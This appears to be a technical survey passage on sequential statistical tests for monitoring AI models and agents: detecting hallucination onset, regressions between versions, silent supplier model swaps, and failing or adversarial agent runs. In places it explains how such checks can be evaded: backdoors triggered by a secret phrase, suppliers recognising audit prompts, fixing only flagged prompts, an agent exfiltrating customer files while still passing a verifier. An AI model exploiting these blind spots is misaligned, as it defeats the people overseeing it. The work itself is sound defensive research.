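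Another method uses the slope of the log density, which doesn't depend on the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. That constant is often the hardest part of a density to compute. *Quickest Change Detection with Diffusion-Integrated Scores* (Adibi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) improves a CUSUM that compares these slopes for normal and changed data. In its test case, two measurements with very different variances both shift, and the older method gives most weight to the one that carries only 1% of the evidence. The older method therefore collects 0.198 nats per observation, or 3.92% of the 5.05 nats available. The new method adds random noise at many scales and combines the slope comparisons, which for normal data recovers the log-likelihood ratio. It cut the detection delay by about 91%.

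The gains were smaller on images, at 39.5–42.7% for a switch from handwritten threes to fives and 6.3–12.6% for a switch from cats to dogs. In both cases, the new method performed about as well as a CUSUM using an ordinary smoothed density estimate. Like a classifier, the new method needs samples of the changed behaviour. Its guarantees also assume that every item in the stream comes from the reference samples, which would not be true of new text from an agent.

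### How late a hallucination detector reacts

Itkin measured how much evidence a learned score loses in detecting that a language model has started to hallucinate, meaning to make claims its source material doesn't support. The test data were 2,700 model-written texts from the RAGTruth collection. Annotators had marked hallucinated passages in 943 of them. The detectors read 33 features of each token, including the probability the model gave it and a measure of whether the source text supported the claim.

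Each detector's threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens of faithful text. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so this is roughly one false alarm per text, which is a high rate for a monitor that interrupts users.

| Detector | Average delay for onsets caught (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
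| Recurrent network, alarm on its current output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11–13 tokens to detect the onsets it did detect. The average hallucinated passage is about 11 tokens long, so many of these alarms came after the passage had ended. The network detected less than a third of onsets. (The paper's summary reports this rate for every detector, but its detailed results give 40% for the decision trees.) When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay was 56–66 tokens.

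Lorden's bound suggests that a much faster detector could exist. Itkin estimated the divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats, which puts the floor on detection delay at ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. This estimate assumes that the 33 features are independent and normally distributed, which they are not. A method without that assumption gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Both figures also assume that successive tokens are independent, although some features span several tokens, so the real floor is probably higher. The bound is also accurate only for long intervals between false alarms, and 100 tokens is short, so 1.3 tokens is a rough benchmark.

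The learned score had a realised information rate of 0.78 nats per token, or 1/4.5 of the estimated divergence. Under the simple formula, this rate implies a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half of the 11.5 observed. Itkin attributes the remaining delay to the short time scale, because successive scores are strongly correlated and the alarm comes before the formula's long-run averages apply.

Attempts to raise the rate mostly failed. Reshaping the score to match the observed frequency of hallucinations raised the rate by 12%. Adding a feature that carried an estimated 0.83 nats of new divergence made no measurable difference, because the trained score did not capture it. Hallucinated and faithful tokens differ more in how widely the features vary than in their averages. A single running score mainly uses the difference in averages, which accounts for only 0.40 nats in the raw features.

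Most of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear classifier came from scoring individual tokens better, which accounted for 12.9 of the 19.3 tokens it saved. Accumulating evidence with a CUSUM accounted for another 4.5. An operator with a weak score is likely to gain more from improving it than from changing the sequential rule. These results come from one collection of texts, and the precise values may not carry over to others.

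### When the baseline is an estimate

Even with a simple log, the operator has only an estimate of P0. Suppose the approved agent's true rate of network calls is 2.5%, but the operator has recorded 2%. The scores for a 6% alternative are then slightly wrong, and the correction factor ω is 0.65 instead of 1. The bound on the false-alarm probability rises from 1% to 0.01^0.65, or about 5%, and the actual probability is between 2.5% and 5%.

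Errors of this size are common when the operator has only 1,000 approved calls. With 20,000 approved calls and an observed rate of 2%, the true rate is unlikely to be above 2.2%, and at 2.2% the bound is about 2%. However, few operators have that many records of a newly approved agent.

### Ranks instead of probabilities

*Conformal test martingales*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, avoid estimating P0 by using ranks. The operator gives each observation a score and computes its *conformal p-value*, the share of observations so far that score lower, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever P0 is. *WATCH* builds on this method by adding weights to account for changing inputs.

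For the tool-call log, a network call scores 1 and any other call scores 0. If 2% of calls so far are network calls, a new network call gets a p-value between 0.98 and 1. A bettor can multiply the wealth by 3 when the p-value is above 0.98 and by 0.94/0.98 otherwise, as in the SPRT. If the approved rate is actually 2.5%, network calls get p-values between 0.975 and 1, and only four in five of them exceed 0.98 and triple the wealth. The average multiplier is still 1, so the false-alarm probability stays at or below alpha.

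Because the p-values have the same distribution for every P0, an operator can also simulate how the wealth behaves under normal conditions. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) does this by replacing the p-values with uniform random numbers. The operator can then look for a threshold lower than 1/alpha without knowing P0.

The method's weakness is that new observations join the comparison group. Suppose an agent makes 100 normal calls, two of which use the network, and then starts using the network on 6% of calls. After another 172 calls, about 12 of the 272 are network calls, or 4.4%. A new network call then gets a p-value above 0.98 only 45% of the time, so the bet wins on about 2.7% of calls. It needs to win on 3.65% to avoid losing on average, so the evidence starts to shrink although the agent is still departing. The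 test can't detect a departure present from the first call, because all the observations come from the same distribution. To detect it, the operator has to put approved records into the comparison group first.

Late changes can also take longer to detect, because a bettor tends to lose wealth while behaviour is normal. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the standard method's delay grows in proportion to the time before the change. They instead start a new bettor at every observation, as in an e-detector. In simulations with normally distributed data, a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and the chance of any false alarm limited to 5%, their median delay for the latest change was about 350 times shorter than the standard method's. They also learn the scoring rule from the data, and prove that the delay then approaches the best possible, ln(γ)/D(P1||P0) for an average run length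 of γ. This result holds in the limit and requires many normal observations before the change to learn from.

A rank test can also miss harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* reports simulations in which only a small fraction of conformal test martingales detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

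### A fixed reference sample

An operator can rank each new observation against a fixed set of approved records, without adding new observations to the set. The ranks are then no longer independent. If the set happens to contain too few network calls, every later network call looks more unusual than it should, and a test that bets on the ranks can accumulate evidence against an agent that is behaving normally.

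Shaer and colleagues deal with this by computing a band that contains the true distribution with a probability of, for example, 95%. They then subtract from each bet's payoff an amount proportional to the size of the bet and the width of the band. A bet gains on average only if the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, has moved from 0.5 by more than that width. With a 95% band, the width is 0.30 for 20 reference records and 0.043 for 1,000. If the share of network calls rises from 2% to 6%, the average rank moves by only 0.02, so the operator would typically need more than 4,600 reference records to detect the change. The method suits scores with many possible values, where a departure can move the ranks much further.

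In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) keep the charge but divide the initial wealth among bettors who start at different times. If the band is wrong with probability δ, the overall false-alarm probability is at most α + (1 − α)δ. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, as it does for the gamblers whose opening stakes total one dollar, and they prove that no method with such a limit on false alarms can do better.

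One test of the method monitored an image classifier's uncertainty on sequences of photographs that became badly distorted after up to 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean photographs, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. On synthetic data that changed at the start, the two methods were about equally fast.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) replaces the band with an exact calculation. Twenty reference scores divide the number line into 21 gaps, and a normal agent's first new score falls into each with probability 1/21. If it falls into the fifth gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next score falls there with probability 2/22. In general, after t − 1 new scores, of which N fell into a given gap, the next falls there with probability (1 +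 N)/(n + t), where n is the number of reference scores. Bets that are fair at these odds keep the overall false-alarm probability at or below alpha.

The methods were also tested on distorted photographs, with the distortion present from the first monitored image. The table shows how many images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Reference images | Exact odds (Kuang and Xia) | Standard conformal test | Charged bets (Shaer and colleagues) |
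|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The choice of what to bet on still matters. A bet on whether scores had moved up or down almost never detected a 50% increase in their standard deviation within 1,000 observations, because high and low scores cancelled out, whereas a bet on whether scores had moved away from the middle detected it almost every time. Splitting the wealth equally between the two bets lets the test detect both kinds of change, and keeps its log-wealth within ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the better bet's.

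No betting strategy can make up for a reference sample that is too small. An unlimited stream eventually determines Q exactly, but it adds no information about the approved behaviour, so the test must still establish that the reference sample did not also come from Q. Kuang and Xia show that the chance of ever detecting a departure is at most the power of the best test, using only the reference sample, of whether that sample came from Q. In the running example with an alpha of 1%, the limit is about 30% with 100 approved calls and 68% with 200, however long the agent runs. With 1,000 there is practically no limit. These limits apply when the operator assumes nothing about the normal rate beyond what the sample shows.

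### Learning what has changed in text

Rank tests reduce each observation to a score, usually one fixed before monitoring starts, and a poorly chosen score can hide the departure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the score change as data arrive. Before each observation, the monitor picks a possible change point, trains a classifier to separate the observations before and after it, and uses the classifier to score the next observation. The bet's payoff is that score minus the average score of a fixed set of normal examples.

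That average is an estimate, so the method's guarantee on average run length holds only in the limit as the set of normal examples grows. In the experiments, 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate. The classifier's training data must exclude those examples, because the classifier could otherwise learn scores that make them look unusually normal.

One version of the monitor trains its classifier on embeddings. Another asks a language model to propose yes/no questions about the text, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. When the share of reviews mentioning the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, the version with questions detected the change fastest and usually found the right question. It was even faster than a fixed monitor whose designers knew what would change and had described it in words, because their description poorly matched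 the actual change in the embeddings.

Another experiment used records from a deployed system at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and clinicians edit them. Its streams came from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Embeddings worked better than questions here because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. Averaging the two monitors worked well in every experiment. The hospital's AI team found the questions more useful for deciding what to do, because the answers showed that clinicians spent less effort restructuring notes and removing unnecessary text after the update.

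These were retrospective tests of a scribe, and the method assumes that observations are independent, but an agent's steps are not. Treating each completed task as one observation could come closer to meeting that assumption, but the monitor would then have to wait for each task to finish. The questions can also be misleading, because a language model may pick out something that changed at the same time as the real cause.

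## Testing whether a model or agent has changed between versions

An operator can test a new version of a model or agent before deploying it, whether the change came from fine-tuning, a supplier's update or an edit to the program that gives the agent its instructions and tools. The tester chooses the prompts, so a change in what users ask for cannot cause an alarm. Any departure is present from the first run, so an SPRT suits this task better than a CUSUM. If the approved version can still be run, the tester can collect more reference behaviour at any time. The drawback is the expense of making runs solely for the test.

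### Wald's test on an agent's pass rate

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the SPRT for regression testing, which checks that a change has not made software worse. An agent attempts the same task repeatedly, and an evaluator marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The reference is an acceptable pass rate, such as 90%, and the alternative is a lower one, such as 80%. With these rates, each fail adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693 to the sum and each pass subtracts 0.118. With an alpha of 5% and a beta of 10%, the thresholds are +2.89 and −2.25.

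For this example, Bhardwaj states an expected length of about 52 runs if the agent still passes 90% of the time and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. Wald's approximation gives about 54 in both cases:

- at 90%, the average final sum is 0.95 × (−2.25) + 0.05 × 2.89 = −1.99, and dividing by the average score of −0.0367 gives 54 runs;
- at 80%, it is 0.10 × (−2.25) + 0.90 × 2.89 = 2.38, and dividing by 0.0444 gives 54 runs.

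The formulas printed in *AgentAssay* give the same figures, except that a sign error in one formula makes the first figure negative. Bhardwaj compares the SPRT with a fixed sample of 109 runs, which does not follow from the cited formula either. That formula gives 190 runs, but it includes a factor of two meant for comparing two estimated rates. Testing one agent against a fixed rate of 90% takes about 101 runs by the normal approximation, so the SPRT saves a little under half of the runs.

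The measured saving was larger. In experiments with four models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and code generation), the SPRT stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, a saving of 78%. But every model passed every time, so 78% is the saving for an agent that never fails. Such an agent lowers the sum by the same amount at each run and always passes the test at the same point, which would be run 20 in the example above. An agent that passes exactly 90% of the time would need more than twice as many runs. Because no model had regressed, the experiments also provide no evidence on how quickly the test detects a decline.

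A pass is also weak evidence against a small decline. In the example, an agent whose pass rate has slipped from 90% to 88% still passes the test about 84% of the time. Capping the number of runs makes larger declines harder to detect too. For routine use, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per task to detect falls of 15 percentage points or more, but with 30 runs and an alpha of 5%, no test can detect a fall from 90% to 75% more than 73% of the time. *AgentAssay* does allow an "inconclusive" verdict, which sends the decision to a person.

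Bhardwaj proposes saving more runs by starting the sum from the evidence in earlier tests. This is risky if those tests were of a different version. Twenty straight passes by the old agent contribute −2.36, which is already below the lower threshold, so the new agent would pass without being run. The error guarantee for this shortcut assumes that the two versions have similar pass rates, which is what the test is supposed to check.

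The runs must also be independent. Some providers store their answer to a request and return it when the request is repeated, so 22 passes may amount to one observation. Bhardwaj suggests varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Pass rates leave out most of what an agent does, so *AgentAssay* also summarises each run in 14 numbers, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. Hotelling's T² test, a standard fixed-sample method, then compares their averages between versions. Bhardwaj reports a detection rate of 86% in one table and 79% in a figure, while tests on the pass rate detected no changes. However, the paper doesn't describe deliberately altering the agent for this comparison and leaves experiments with induced regressions for later, so nobody can tell how many of the detections were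 false alarms.

The highest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored records instead of running the agent. This works for questions about a version that has already run, but finding a regression in a new version requires running it, as Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

### When the old version's rate is uncertain

The SPRT is sound if the 90% pass rate is a requirement, but unreliable if it is an estimate of how the old agent behaved. An operator may get that estimate from a trial in which the old agent passed 45 of 50 attempts. The agent's true pass rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If it is 85.5%, an unchanged agent fails the SPRT about 44% of the time.

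The operator can avoid the estimate by running both versions on each task and counting only the tasks on which they disagree. If the versions are equally good at every task, a disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, whatever their pass rate, so the reference probability is 50%. If the pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80% in the new version and the runs are independent, only the old version passes on 18% of tasks (0.90 × 0.20) and only the new version passes on 8% (0.10 × 0.80). About 69% of disagreements then favour the old version.

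An SPRT of 69% against 50% gives 0.076 nats per disagreement. Only 26% of pairs disagree, so each pair gives 0.020 nats on average, and the test needs about 120 pairs, or 240 runs. This is more than four times as many runs as the test against a known 90%. Some of the extra runs are unavoidable because the operator now has to learn about both versions.

### The behavioural-shift audit

Two models can have the same pass rate but differ in, for example, how offensive their worst answers are. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of a score. The test is meant for companies that want to know whether fine-tuning a model for one purpose has changed its behaviour elsewhere, and for regulators that want to check through a supplier's interface that a model still behaves like the version they certified.

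The auditor sends each prompt to both versions and scores both responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the approved version's score b and the current version's score b′. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, sets the bet, and the wealth is multiplied by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).

The network's output lies strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the multiplier is positive. If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the multiplier averages 1. Between bets, the network retrains to maximise the average logarithm of the multiplier on the data so far.

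The running product, the threshold of 1/alpha and the proof by Ville's inequality are the same as in the one-sided SPRT. A bet replaces the likelihood ratio because the auditor knows neither version's distribution. For yes/no scores, the two are nearly the same. Suppose each prompt leads to one tool call, and the score records whether the call used the network. If the approved version does so 2% of the time and the current version 6%, the best bet multiplies the running product by 1.52 when only the current version uses the network, by 0.48 when only the approved version does, and by 1 otherwise. These are the likelihood ratios for a test that uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree. At an alpha of 1%, the test with this bet takes about 426 prompts, compared with 172 for an SPRT that uses both known rates. It would take more if a neural network had to learn the bet.

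An auditor who wants to ignore small differences can set a tolerance, ε, and divide every multiplier by e^ε, which reduces the accumulated log evidence by ε nats per prompt. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest difference in the average of φ that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the divided multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

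The detection guarantee is weaker. In the network-call example, the distance is just under 0.04, but the best bet earns only 0.0108 nats per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.02, the versions differ by nearly twice the permitted amount, yet every bet loses money in the long run and the test may never raise an alarm. The proof that the test eventually detects every departure beyond the tolerance assumes that the network finds bets with positive growth, and none exist in this case. The problem does not arise when the tolerance is zero.

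Richter and colleagues tested the method on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using an alpha of 5%. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue prompts from a public collection and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automated service that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. To produce models with known departures, they fine-tuned on 50,000 harmful answers and saved ten versions during training.

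| Comparison | Tolerance | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three models with itself, using different random seeds | 0 | 24 per model, up to 4,000 prompts each | Alarms in fewer than 5% of tests |
| Llama 3 with versions fine-tuned on harmful answers | 0 | 48 per version, up to 2,000 prompts each | Almost 80% detection even for the versions closest to the original |
| Llama 3 with five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | 24 per version, up to 4,000 prompts each | Detection in every test |
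| Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, on translation quality | 0.0072 | 32 | Detection in nearly every test after 100 prompts |

A false-alarm rate below 5% in 24 tests means at most one false alarm. Twenty-four tests are too few to distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 10%, so confidence in the false-alarm rate rests mainly on the proof.

The third comparison shows why an operator might run such an audit after a routine update. Fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to toxicity raised the average toxicity score. The worst version, fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less often.

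To choose a tolerance, Richter and colleagues measured how far an acceptable change moved the scores. For toxicity, they changed the sampling settings and measured a distance of 0.0038. At a tolerance of 0.076, the distance to the model that refused less, the tests mostly raised no alarm. For one version, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% at two tolerance settings, with three alarms in 24 tests. This is weak evidence of a fault, because three or more alarms would occur by chance up to 12% of the time. The estimated distances also kept rising as the network received more training data, which is a more serious problem. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore depends on how the auditor estimated it, and another auditor could not easily reuse it.

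For translation, the acceptable change was adding worked examples to the prompt, which raised Llama 3's average score on a standard quality measure from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, scored 0.297. The test was right to raise an alarm for Aya-23-8B, but that model was the better one. An auditor who wants to know whether a change made the output better or worse has to look at the scores after the alarm.

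### Which answers to check by hand

Scoring hundreds of prompts automatically is cheap, but human judgement is expensive, and a second language model acting as a judge makes mistakes. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use the judge to choose which answers a person should check. Their method, SOLD, tests whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it unchanged within a tolerance. It limits the chance of a wrong decision to alpha, no matter how early the checking stops.

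Each prompt has an outcome Y, which is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If both versions give the same final answer, Y is 0 and nobody needs to check. For every other prompt, the judge gives a predicted outcome m. After a person has checked one prompt, the estimated change in accuracy is

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r,

where μ is the judge's average prediction over all prompts and r is how often the method selects this prompt relative to uniform sampling. Dividing by r compensates for checking some prompts more often than others, so Z is right on average even if the judge is biased. The test bets on Z, and a poor judge slows it down without making it less reliable.

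Four one-sided tests use the same checked answers. Two test whether the change is above or below the tolerance for improvement, and two do the same for decline. Each test rejects when its wealth reaches 2/alpha. For any true change, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of at most two true hypotheses, so its probability is at most alpha/2 + alpha/2 = alpha.

The usual rule for choosing prompts, Neyman allocation, minimises the variance of the estimate, so it rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident. This can make betting very slow. Suppose that for half the prompts the judge gives a 99% chance that only the new version is right and a 1% chance that only the old one is, and that for the other half it gives 50% to each. Neyman allocation selects the uncertain prompts five times as often. A single wrong confident prediction then produces an estimate of about −5.5, so the bettor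 has to keep every bet small enough that such an estimate would not wipe out its wealth.

Zhou and colleagues instead set a minimum selection rate for each prompt, proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. In the example, selecting prompts in exactly that proportion limits the worst estimate to −1.0 and permits bets more than five times as large. With a tolerance of two percentage points and an alpha of 5%, the test then declares an improvement after about 27 selections on average, compared with 52 under Neyman allocation, even if the judge's probabilities are exactly right.

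In simulations and on two sets of real questions, SOLD needed fewer human labels than every other method that Zhou and colleagues tried. Under Neyman allocation, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels required, because a more confident judge increased the number of prompts that the rule almost never selected. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, as alpha shrinks, no procedure based on these judge-corrected estimates needs fewer selections than SOLD, but the proof does not cover procedures that use the labels in other ways.

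Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study the related problem of measuring a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. They use the records of earlier models to predict which questions it will get right. They produce a *confidence sequence*, a range of plausible accuracies that shrinks with each answer and has, for example, at least a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every moment. To build it, they run a separate test against each possible accuracy and remove the values whose test statistics reach 1/alpha. If the approved version is known to score 85% on the same questions, the tester can conclude that the new version differs once 85% falls outside the range.

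Hsu and Shekhar build these tests in two ways. One uses a true likelihood ratio between the predicted accuracies and the closest set of accuracies that has the average being tested. The other bets on an estimate like Z. Wrong predictions hurt the likelihood-ratio version more, while rarely selected questions hurt the betting version more, for the same reason as in SOLD. In their preliminary experiments on synthetic data, selecting questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the adaptive rules. Part of the difference from SOLD's results may be that SOLD's judge reads the new version's answers, whereas Hsu and Shekhar have to predict from other models. A tester without a good judge loses little by starting with uniform sampling.

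### Models behind a commercial interface

A customer who rents a model through an interface may not learn that the supplier has changed it, and the approved version may no longer be available after the change. The audit by Richter and colleagues needs responses from both versions. The customer can store the approved version's responses in advance, but may use each one only once within a running test. Otherwise the test would count a few unusual responses as new evidence each time they were reused.

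If the approved model is openly available, the customer can run a private copy and compare its responses with the interface's. For each prompt, the copy produces 99 responses, and the customer ranks the interface's response among them by some score, such as length. If the interface serves the same model with the same settings, all 100 ranks are equally likely. The customer can check a set number of ranks once for uniformity, which is a fixed-sample test, or test sequentially by betting on each rank as it arrives. If the interface's response falls in the top half 60% of the time, an SPRT designed to detect that change needs about 229 prompts at an alpha of 1%.

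Some interfaces also return the log-probability of each token. Repeated requests for the same token tend to give nearly the same value, so even a small change in the model can stand out from the noise. If the change moves the value by two standard deviations, each request provides an average of 2 nats of evidence, and an SPRT built for that shift needs about three requests. Comparing the averages of two fixed batches every day at an alpha of 1% would produce three or four false alarms a year on an unchanged model, which a sequential test would avoid. New hardware or software at the supplier can also move the values, so a test this sensitive may flag a change when the model's behaviour hasn't changed in any way that matters.

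A supplier could hide a change by recognising the audit prompts and sending only those to the old model. Using prompts that resemble the customer's normal traffic makes this harder, as does replacing them regularly. Methods that run both versions on each prompt don't need a new baseline when the prompts are replaced, as long as the approved version or a copy of it still runs.

### Behaviour on prompts outside the test

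A passed test covers only the prompts that the tester chose, which is the strongest reason to distrust it. SOLD explicitly tests the change in accuracy over a given pool of prompts. If the tester draws that pool at random from real use, the result is also evidence about average behaviour in similar use, but a pool written by hand does not support that conclusion.

Random sampling still detects concentrated changes slowly. Suppose a new version uses the network on every Portuguese request but otherwise behaves as approved, and that these requests make up 0.1% of the total. Its overall rate of network calls rises from 2% to 2.098%, and an SPRT built for exactly that rate would need about 190,000 prompts at an alpha of 1%. In a separate test on Portuguese requests, each request would add ln(1/0.02) = 3.9 nats, so two would be enough. If the tester divided the prompts into 50 categories and lowered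 alpha for each to keep the overall limit at 1%, the Portuguese test would need three requests.

Dividing the prompts works when the tester can guess where behaviour might change. It does not detect a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears, unless a test prompt contains that phrase. Otherwise, both versions respond identically and the divergence is zero. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can miss such isolated changes, and the other methods here can miss them too.

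If testers reuse the same prompts, developers who see which ones caused an alarm can fix the behaviour on those prompts alone, and the next version will pass without having improved elsewhere. A tolerance can also hide a gradual decline, as a constantly updated baseline does. If each update may lose up to two percentage points of accuracy from the previous version, ten updates can lose nearly 20 points without an alarm, unless the tester also compares each one with the originally approved version.

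## Monitoring agents while they run

Once an agent is deployed, users choose its tasks, and the operator can't repeat a payment or an email to get a second observation. But an alarm can stop the agent before it does more damage. The operator may want to know whether the current run (one attempt at one task) is going wrong, or whether the agent has departed from its approved behaviour over many runs.

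The tool-call test is too slow to help within a run. An agent whose behaviour has departed from the reference distribution produces about 0.5 nats of evidence over a 20-call task, but an alarm at an alpha of 1% requires 4.61 nats. A monitor that has to decide during the run needs more information from each step.

### Stopping a run that is likely to fail

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a second model that scores the run after each step. It tests the null hypothesis that the run will end in a correct answer against the alternative that it will not. The reference distribution is therefore the distribution of verifier scores over successful runs.

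One way to estimate the likelihood ratio is to use a separate classifier for each step number. The classifier for step 5 reads the first five scores and estimates the probability that the run will fail. The odds of failure, corrected for how common failure is overall, give the likelihood ratio. Because each classifier reads all the scores so far, the scores don't have to be independent.

By Ville's inequality, a threshold of 1/alpha would keep the chance of a false alarm at or below alpha if the ratios were exact. Because they are estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues choose the threshold from data. They set aside half of their labelled runs and record the highest ratio that each successful run in that half reached at any step. If few of these maxima exceed the threshold, the monitor will stop few successful runs, however long the runs are. They set the threshold slightly higher to allow for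 an unlucky sample, which keeps the overall chance of stopping a successful run at or below alpha.

A smaller alpha requires more successful runs. With the settings used, the half of the data reserved for setting the threshold must contain at least 49 successes for an alpha of 10%, 116 for 5% and 765 for 1%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the test never raises an alarm. The live runs must also resemble the labelled ones, so a new model or a new kind of task requires new labels.

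An operator still needs this step even if the verifier's probabilities are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier correctly rates 99% of runs as 0.5% likely to succeed and the other 1% as 50% likely. Stopping only the runs rated below 1% would still stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-rated group is so large.

In tests on replayed runs from Claude Sonnet 4 and two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, the method kept false alarms within the limit on all six sets of questions. The questions covered mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. The table shows the results on one set, HotpotQA, with alpha at 40%.

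| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from data (*E-valuator*) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, threshold from data | 12% | 36% |

Few operators would accept losing 31% of their good runs. The verifiers were weak, which limits any test built on them. They rated a successful run above a failing one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the questions.

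The savings from stopping early were modest too. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84%, so the method used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer. In the best case Sadhuka and colleagues mention, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens, or 11% fewer tokens per correct answer. Methods that used the verifier's scores without estimating a ratio needed more than 98% of the tokens on MATH to reach similar accuracy.

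A failed run does not prove that an agent's behaviour has departed from the reference distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 got 43% of the MATH problems wrong while behaving normally. Conversely, an agent that had started copying customer files to an outside server might still complete every task correctly and so pass the verifier.

The operator can use the alarms from single runs as the records for a second test across runs. Suppose the monitor stops 60% of failing runs and 5% of successful ones, and the approved agent fails on 10% of its runs. The monitor then stops 10.5% of all runs, and 43% of the runs it stops would have succeeded. If a departure raises the failure rate to 20%, the monitor stops 16% of runs, and a one-sided SPRT on the share of runs stopped needs about 326 runs to detect the change at an alpha of 1%. Stopping runs early saves tokens, but the operator can't see how those runs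 would have ended. If the operator let flagged runs finish and checked the answers from every run, an SPRT on the failure rate itself would need about 104 runs.

### Revoking a deployment

The operator may also want a rule for permanently withdrawing an agent. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that an approval test, no matter how strict, cannot by itself limit what happens after the test ends. Singh proposes a monitor that keeps running and can permanently revoke the approval.

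The operator chooses H, the number of tasks the approval covers, and registers p0, an acceptable rate of bad outcomes, such as 2%. The monitor is a mixture like the earlier one over four network-call rates, but it gives equal weight to H alternative rates of bad outcomes, spaced evenly between p0 and 100%. It revokes the agent's approval when the mixture reaches 1/alpha, so an agent whose probability of a bad outcome never exceeds p0 has at most an alpha chance of losing its approval.

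The mixture also limits the harm before revocation. As long as the agent is running, the mixture is below 1/alpha, so none of its H likelihood ratios can have reached H/alpha. One of the alternatives is always close to the observed rate of bad outcomes, and its likelihood ratio grows with the KL divergence between that rate and p0. If the observed rate were too far above p0, the ratio would already have passed H/alpha. For H of at least eight, it follows that the number of bad outcomes in excess of the registered rate is never more than

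√(½H(ln(H/alpha) + ε)) + 1,

where ε = (1 − p0)/(4p0) allows for the gap between the observed rate and the nearest alternative. The final 1 is the outcome that triggers the alarm.

With p0 at 2% and alpha at 1%, the limit is 34 excess bad outcomes in 100 tasks, 110 in 1,000 and 362 in 10,000. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it falls from 34% of tasks to 3.6%. When bad outcomes are rare, the actual worst case is well below this limit. A rule built for a single alternative has no comparable limit, because its sum falls on average when the true rate is only slightly above p0, and the excess can then grow in proportion to the number of tasks. In Singh's exact calculations for 100 opportunities in two simulated robot tasks, the worst-case excess with the mixture was about 14 events in each task. With a single alternative, it was 35 in the first and 24 in the second.

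Singh also ran the monitor on 48 sandboxed deployments of 24 agent tasks each, in which an adversary tried to cause violations. Violations fell from 12.0 per deployment without a monitor to 4.7 with the single-alternative rule and 3.8 with the mixture, which revoked 45 of the 48 deployments. Neither rule raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an active adversary, which is consistent with any false-alarm probability up to about 6%.

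Much of the reduction in violations came from the agents doing less work. Under the mixture, they carried out an average of 12.2 tasks instead of 24. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.2 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations.

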